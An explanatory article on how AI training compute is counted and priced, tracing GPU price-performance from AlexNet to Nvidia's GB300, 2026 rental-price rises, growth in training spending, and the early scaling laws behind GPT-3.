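# Compute, data and cost in AI training, and what drives demand for AI hardware

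## How training compute is counted and paid for

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, occupies thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months, and the developer has to buy or rent them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that language models get smoothly and predictably better at predicting text as the model, the training text and the compute grow together. Developers keep paying for more compute because of this pattern, and much of the spending on AI chips since 2020 assumes that it will continue.

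The unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed as the number of these operations it performs each second. The quantities are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In each layer of the model, the chip multiplies incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. A large model has dozens of layers. The parameters start out random, and the output is gibberish until training adjusts them.

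Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used web text containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely, working on a large batch of text at a time. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a general-purpose model with wide knowledge of language and the world, which does not yet fit what users want from it. Later stages use much smaller datasets to adapt the model to users' needs.

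The measure of success in pretraining is the loss, and lower is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. No model can reach zero on real text, because the next word is not always predictable.

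Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It goes on for as long as people use the model, and it competes with training for hardware: developers use the same kinds of chips for research, training and inference, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out. (Epoch AI is a research institute that measures the AI industry.)

### Six operations per parameter per token

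A short formula gives the compute of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from counting the operations that training performs for each parameter on each token.

In the forward pass, which turns an input into a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, making two operations per token. In the backward pass, the chip works through the layers from last to first and calculates two results for each parameter. The first is how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly, which determines the parameter's adjustment. The second is how much the loss would change if the incoming number changed, which is needed to adjust earlier layers because that number was the output of one of them. Each result takes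 one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook from Google DeepMind researchers, gives the same derivation for whole matrices. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

The rule is an approximation. Its main omission is part of attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. The compute needed for those comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, but in a large model it remains a small share of the total until passages are very long. The textbook estimates that in a model that represents each token with about 8,000 numbers, comparing tokens takes as much compute as everything else only when passages reach about 64,000 tokens.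 *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, tested the factor of six directly, and a formula built from the same count came within 2 percent of what an automatic operation counter recorded.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called "experts", and the model sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, the ones that a single token uses. Beam, the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, but it picks 8 of 256 experts in each such layer and uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining ran over 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give a figure more than twenty times as large.

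### From operations to chip-hours and dollars

A chip's data sheet lists its peak speed, the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) it could perform if it were never idle. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

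Because chips differ widely in speed, people often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database adds up the peak 8-bit speeds of all the chips and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure for one H100. A chip with an 8-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s counts as about two. Nvidia's data sheet lists double the H100 figure, but that speed applies only "with sparsity", a shortcut for calculations with many zeros that, as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training mostly doesn't use. H100-equivalents measure peak speed, not how much training a data center actually gets done.

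Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100 percent mainly because chips wait for data from their own memory or for results from other chips. Spreading a model over more chips adds to the waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the idle time at roughly 15 to 25 percent when a model runs as a four-stage pipeline. The guide recommends a utilization target above 40 percent for training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs.

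A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. With a price for it, the cost of a run follows:

cost = C ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization) × price per chip-second

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at 40 percent utilization. At that rate, the run takes 1.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. It costs $8.3 million at $2 per chip-hour and takes 17 days on 10,000 chips.

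Two dollars an hour is currently on the low side. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October 2026. The hypothetical run would cost $11 million at the transaction price and almost $15 million at the advertised price.

Utilization can cause an even larger error in the estimate. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At peak speed for the whole period, they would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times the compute the formula gives for the model. Most of the gap comes from low utilization, which was 21 percent when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18 percent because the chips took half an hour or more to return to normal speed after each restart. The rest comes from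 lost time. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, the cluster did other work for 1.7 days, and only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into training steps that were kept in the final model.

Multiplying the peak by 18 percent and again by 77 percent gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within a tenth of the formula's answer. This is only weak confirmation, because Reflection used the rule of six to calculate its utilization. The hardware does settle which N to use, because all 501 billion parameters would imply 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times what the chips could have done at peak. If the hypothetical run achieved only an eighth of peak speed overall, as Beam did, it would cost about $26 million at $2 an hour. Outsiders seldom know such details, and Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way even on its most confident compute estimates.

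The formula also covers only pretraining. Beam then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. This stage used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, more than twice the chip-hours of pretraining. Most of those chips were running inference to generate the attempts.

### Buying, renting and amortizing

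The cost of a training run can mean at least three things. A developer that rents chips pays the hourly price per chip times the number of chip-hours, as in the example. A developer that buys chips pays for them up front. If each chip, with its share of the servers and the network, costs $40,000, the 10,000 chips in the example would cost $400 million. But the run uses them for only 17 days, and afterwards they are available for other work.

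The amortized cost charges the run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it takes up. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, define it as the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves it worth about 72 percent of its price after a year. For a short run their formula comes to

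amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. The invented run comes to $6.1 million this way, a little less than the rent and about a sixty-fifth of the purchase price.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, while amortized hardware and energy for the training came to $40 million. The larger figure is roughly what a newcomer would have had to raise before training anything, and the smaller one is the revenue needed from the model to cover the use of the machines. Neither includes salaries or the experiments and failed attempts that precede a final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that these experiments and attempts bring the compute for a whole project to between 1.2 and 4 times that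 of the final run.

### Growth rates and power laws

Compute, chip speeds and spending tend to grow exponentially, meaning that they multiply by about the same factor every year. If that factor is g, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln g years, and small differences in g compound quickly.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplies another by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample training text, loss is proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or a model some 9,000 times as large.

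| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after five years | Loss after five years, if parameters grow at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 7.6× | 86% of the starting loss |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× | 77% |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | 525× | 62% |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× | 54% |

The values in the last column fall slowly, even where those in the third grow rapidly. To reduce the loss by the same percentage every year, a developer has to multiply the size of its models by the same factor each year, rather than add the same amount.

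Cheaper computation offsets part of the cost of using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, enough to cut the price of an unchanged training run by a third each year. Over a somewhat longer period, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Training costs therefore keep rising, because compute use grows faster than its price falls. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives a yearly rise of about 3.4-fold, close to the 3.5-fold rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports. These figures don't explain why developers want five times as much compute each year, or how long suppliers can keep providing it.

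## Nvidia's processors from AlexNet to the GB300: the falling price of computation

Nvidia's H100 and GB300 are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made to draw video games. To draw one frame, a GPU computes the colors of millions of pixels, running the same short program for each. Most pixels don't depend on one another, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a few fast cores that can switch between unrelated tasks. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores, and large groups of them apply the same instruction to different numbers simultaneously.

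Neural networks, the family of models that includes language models, involve the same kind of work. When a network processes a batch of inputs, most of the arithmetic in each layer consists of multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, and the chip can calculate the entries in any order or all at once. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, and each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so reusing each number reduces the time the cores spend waiting for data.

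Gamers bought graphics cards in large numbers, which paid for the design of the chips long before AI developers were important customers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia replaced separate circuits for different graphics steps in 2006 with one uniform set of cores that could perform a wider range of operations. Researchers could program these cores for other purposes using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A university laboratory could then buy cards for a few hundred dollars each, although it could never have paid for their development.

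### AlexNet and the $20,000 system

AlexNet, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, made GPUs the standard hardware for neural networks. Its creators at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labeled images and won the 2012 ImageNet competition for image recognition by a wide margin. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. That memory limited the size of the network, and the creators expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

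A GTX 580 can perform roughly 10¹² operations a second on large matrices, so AlexNet's whole training run took about 10¹⁸ FLOP at most. An H100 at 40 percent utilization can do that much computation in under an hour, for less than $3 in rent at the October 2026 transaction price.

At about the same time, Google trained a network with more than a billion parameters on CPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports this attempt to build a face detector from unlabeled frames of YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, then trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on twelve consumer GPUs, with four GTX 680 cards in each of three servers. Google's system cost around $1 million and the GPU system around $20,000, according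 to The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took the figures from Wired and didn't specify how many servers the smaller sum would buy.

The fiftyfold saving came partly from how the GPUs were connected and how the model was split among them. One GPU could calculate the adjustments to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least 8 seconds. Coates and colleagues linked their servers with InfiniBand, a much faster network, and gave each GPU a different part of the model.

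Their first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion, because each artificial neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, so the work didn't form large matrices. They changed the network to suit the chip, as developers still do, by having whole blocks of neurons share a patch. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

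The team used its savings to train a bigger network on 16 servers. It had more than 11 billion parameters, 6.5 times as many as Google's largest. The extra size didn't improve face detection. The Register reported that the best neuron for the task was right 86.5 percent of the time in the largest network and 88.2 percent in one with 1.8 billion parameters.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia now sells a separate line of GPUs for data centers. Their prices have risen steeply, from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. But the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs roughly $42,000, about 5.5 times as much as the P100 after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI puts its performance at about 200 times that of the P100, which makes it about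 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years.

The price of a single chip is no longer a good measure of the price of computation, partly because what is sold as one chip is now larger. Nvidia's GPUs grew until they approached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece. With Blackwell, the 2024 generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia began joining two such pieces into one GPU. Data-center GPUs also carry high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that gaming cards lack.

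A comparison of two chips leaves out what most buyers actually bought, so in 2026 Epoch AI took a different approach. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divided the total by the dollars that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. It measures performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with, so a chip that runs twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long does not score higher. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in larger quantities count for more, and for most of the period those were Nvidia's.

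The table below applies the formula to the estimates of sales and prices that Epoch AI published.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

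Nearly all of the improvement in performance per dollar came after mid-2024. Until then, most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200, whose price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Buyers who wanted more computation bought more of the same chips at almost the same price. Performance per dollar rose quickly once they began switching to Blackwell. A chip's specifications are fixed once it is on sale, so as long as Nvidia keeps its prices steady, most of the gain comes when buyers move to a new generation.

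A trend line through the twelve quarters rises by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. The series contains only one change of generation, so the estimate depends considerably on where the series begins and ends, and it is weak evidence for a forecast.

Older studies found slower progress. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites a doubling of computing speed per dollar about every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling about every two years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 41 percent a year, before counting the gains from lower precision. Different methods may explain part of the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize earlier work for giving a lot of weight to chips that few people use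 and for treating the specialized matrix circuits separately from the rest of the chip. They estimate that for Nvidia's data-center GPUs, the only chips their growth estimates cover, speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years.

### Transistors, design and shorter numbers

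Three things made the chips better. Manufacturers fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) onto each square millimeter of silicon, a long-running trend known as Moore's law. Nvidia's designers devoted more of those transistors to the operations that neural networks use. And developers learned to work with less precise numbers.

The most important design change was the Tensor Core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the chip's basic time step. The first Tensor Core multiplied two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) and added a third in one cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so the core performed 64 of each per cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices.

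No source gives an exact split between the gains from better transistors and those from better design, but Del Sozzo and colleagues provide a rough clue. Speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and neural networks don't, grew only 20 to 40 percent a year (doubling every 2.05 to 3.79 years), depending on the group of GPUs, compared with 62 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. Both kinds of circuit could use the same improving transistors, so much of the gap must come from Nvidia's choice to design for AI. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Nvidia also gave 64-bit circuits a lower priority.

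The third source, lower precision, works because neural networks tolerate rounding. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number three or four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and as a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4, or three halvings, makes a chip about eight times as fast. This is in line with the gain of "up to an order of magnitude" that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports for low-precision formats and similar specialization.

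Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, since common formats already used only 8 or 4 bits and had little or no room to go lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would predict. The claim rests on comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which gives a rate of progress nearly double the one they find.

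Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, which removes most of this distortion, though apparently not all of it for the GB300. The GB300's price and score imply about 6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, but its 16-bit speed, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the Beam run, accounts for only 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The rest comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more than four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on this chip. A developer that trains in 16-bit numbers gets about 1.4 times as much peak speed per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 2.3 times by Epoch AI's measure.

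### Peak speed, memory and margin

All of these figures describe peak speed, and useful speed can improve more slowly. Reflection achieved 21 percent utilization on its GB300s when the Beam run was going smoothly, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 4 × 10¹⁴. By these figures, the GB300 costs 60 percent more but does less than a fifth more useful work. Beam is a single run with unusually low utilization, and other developers may well get more out of the same hardware. Still, software for a new chip takes time to mature, and price-performance figures based on data sheets don't account for that delay.

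Utilization is low partly because memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that GPU memory capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can read or write each second) doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. The number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte has therefore doubled about every two and a half years, so the chip has to reuse each number more to stay busy. Large matrix multiplications allow this reuse, but inference often doesn't. A model that writes one token at a time has to read its active parameters again for every token, and when it serves only a few users at once, it uses each parameter in only a few operations per read. For that kind of work, buyers gain more from faster memory than from a higher peak speed.

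The price of a chip also excludes the server, the network, the building and the power supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes these additional costs as substantial. If they fall more slowly than the price of computation, so does the cost of a whole data center per unit of compute.

Nvidia's margin is the share of a chip's price that it keeps after paying for production. Epoch AI calls this margin "relatively high" and gives it as a reason why Nvidia's chips provide less computation per dollar than some others. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own data centers, provided about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favors Google because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers pay the full market price. The difference may help explain why the largest buyers want their own chips,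 though it isn't a measure of Nvidia's margin.

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, is a clearer case of price not following performance. It provided about a third as much computation per dollar as the H100, yet buyers spent as much as $4.4 billion on it in one quarter. US export controls kept Nvidia's better chips out of China, and Chinese customers had few alternatives.

If Nvidia's high margin shrank, buyers would get more computation per dollar without any technical progress. Competition hasn't forced it down so far. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best GPUs from AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia, but not by enough to shift the market.

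### Rents rose in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most people had expected the H100 to become cheaper to rent once Blackwell chips, with their 2.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar, were widely available, because a new chip that does the same work for less normally pulls down the price of the old one.

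SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rental deals, attributes the rise to higher demand and tighter supply. Demand jumped as people began using AI agents, which work through long tasks and consume far more tokens than a conversation does. A shortage of memory chips made servers more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies therefore delayed or cancelled planned clusters, which kept that capacity off the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

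Prices fluctuated but stayed high for the rest of the year. On September 7, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, 22 percent more than a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Over the previous 30 days, the price had ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much. Because the B200 has a little over twice the H100's 16-bit speed, renters were paying nearly the same price per operation for the H100, a 2022 chip, as for the B200, a 2024 chip.

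Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests that open-weight models help explain the demand for older chips. Anyone can download these models and run them on rented hardware, and the cheapest one at a given level of intelligence completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn makes its money in this market and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the rents also support it. H100s are also getting old for frontier work, so their rent increasingly depends on other uses. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a given chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release, and the H100 passed that age in 2026.

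The spot price of renting a B200, the rate for immediate use without a long commitment, rose 28 percent from May to November 2026, according to Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. The smaller increases on longer contracts may mean that buyers and sellers expect supply to catch up with demand eventually.

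Computation therefore became more expensive in 2026 for developers that rent chips. If the hourly rate for the same chip rises by 40 percent, five times the compute costs seven times as much. Epoch AI's data on chip purchases end in December 2025, before most of this increase, so they do not show whether price-performance for buyers kept improving at 49 percent a year in 2026.

### How much of the growth is spending

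The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Training compute is growing fivefold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so spending per run has to grow about 3.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute and spending for the other three quarters. Other estimates of price-performance give similar results.

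| Growth in performance per dollar | Basis | Growth in spending needed for 5× compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32× | Older trend, doubling every 2.5 years | 3.8× |
| 1.36× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.7× |
| 1.49× | Epoch AI's central estimate | 3.4× |
| 1.66× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.0× |

Even in the most favorable row, spending still triples every year. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the total computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Spending grew 16-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so spending again accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

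Our World in Data finds that the compute used to train AI systems grew about 1.5-fold a year from 1950 to 2010, close to the rate at which computation per dollar has improved recently. At that rate of improvement, falling prices would have let researchers more or less keep up on a constant budget. From 2010 to 2025, training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, far faster than any improvement chip makers have delivered.

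The calculation combines series from different periods. The fivefold growth in compute dates from 2020 and the 49 percent from 2023, so the result of 3.4 doesn't strictly describe either period, though it is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 for training costs. The calculation also leaves out gains from lower precision. A training run's compute is a count of operations at any precision, but Epoch AI's price-performance measure excludes the speed gained by using shorter numbers. If developers doubled their speed over five years by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the computation they got per dollar grew by a further 15 percent a year, and spending had to grow only about 2.9-fold a year.

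In a 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Over five years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies the cost of a run by 80, and 3.5-fold growth multiplies it by 525. For the lower figure to describe the same models over the same years as the fivefold annual growth in compute, computation per dollar would have had to more than double every year. But the lower figure starts earlier and covers a different selection of models, including some that weren't language models.

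## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models

Cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Developers paid for the rest largely because experiments between 2017 and 2020 had shown that bigger training runs produce better models and that the size of the improvement is predictable.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, found an early version of this pattern in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the portion of each dataset they used each time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law as the amount of data grew. The exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35 in size, while most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. A better network design lowered the whole error curve but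 left its slope unchanged. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Hestness and colleagues suggested using such curves to estimate how much data and compute an improvement would require.

### Three straight lines

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied language models in much greater detail. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The compute used in the training runs varied by a factor of 100 million.

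The team measured the effect of model size by training each model on the full dataset until it had almost stopped improving. They measured the effect of data by training one fairly large model on smaller and smaller portions of the text, ending each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they tracked every model's loss throughout training and took the lowest loss any model had reached at each amount of compute. They then adjusted the resulting curve for runs that had processed too much text at a time to be efficient.

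They plotted the loss on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On such axes a power law is a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. All three plots came out straight:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

L is the loss, and N, D and C stand for parameters, training tokens and compute, as in the rule of six. Each formula applies when the other quantities are large enough not to limit the model. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as each quantity increases.

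| Quantity | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of the starting loss | 9,000× |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 80% | 1,500× |
| Compute | 0.050 | 89% | 1,000,000× |

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Compute has the smallest exponent because it is split between parameters and tokens, so a tenfold increase in compute can't provide ten times as much of each.

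Other choices mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The models had trained only on the Reddit-linked pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell almost in parallel with their loss on those pages, so the trend was not limited to one dataset.

### The advice to build larger models

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. Their larger models learned more from each token, so they needed less text to reach a given loss. The team also advised stopping training early, while the loss was still about 10 percent above the level where it would settle. They estimated that this took 65 percent less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller model almost to its limit. "Big models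 may be more important than big data," they wrote. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model later showed that Kaplan's team had given too little weight to data.

Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out a contradiction in the laws. If developers followed the advice, their training text would grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. The team calculated that this would happen near 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down by then. That was far more compute than any run in their study used, but a few months later GPT-3 used more than a third of it.

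### GPT-3 as a bet on the laws

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run, and OpenAI's count was 3.14 × 10²³. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, the same run would take about 218,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $600,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. In 2020 OpenAI had to use the much slower V100.

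GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and ten times as many as any earlier model that used all of its parameters for every token. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring further gains, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. For the compute used to train GPT-3, their formula gives a larger model, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters.

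With GPT-3, OpenAI moved far from the usual practice by training larger models on less data for a given amount of compute. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from 2019, had 355 million parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. OpenAI used about the same compute to train a smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens.

Scaling up worked, at least as measured by loss. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and extended the compute trend by another factor of 100. Over that range, an exponent of 0.050 implies a 21 percent drop in loss. Brown and colleagues found "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law", though they thought the curve might be starting to bend.

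### Estimating the result before paying for it

For a company, the smoothness of the curve matters as much as its slope, because a smooth curve lets it forecast the result of a large training run, which is rare for research projects that expensive. Before a $100 million run, a developer can train several models with a thousandth of the compute, for about $100,000 each, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the full-size model's loss.

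The forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend leaving some of the pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. Even a small error in the exponent can be expensive. If the true exponent is 0.045 and the developer estimates 0.050, the final loss after a thousandfold increase in compute will be about 3.5 percent higher than predicted. At an exponent of 0.050, making up that difference takes twice the compute.

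A developer may also be able to train a model at full size only once. OpenAI tried to remove standard test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. The team found the mistake but couldn't afford to retrain the model.

### Loss and abilities

The scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next token, but not what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned about this, comparing the loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which inventions produced it.

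GPT-3's most important new ability was learning a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a model further on thousands of examples for each new task. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. The LAMBADA test measures how well a model guesses the last word of a passage. Other researchers had recently concluded from slow progress on this test that much larger hardware and datasets were "not the path forward". The best earlier model was right 68 percent of the time, while GPT-3 reached 76 percent without examples and 86 percent with them.

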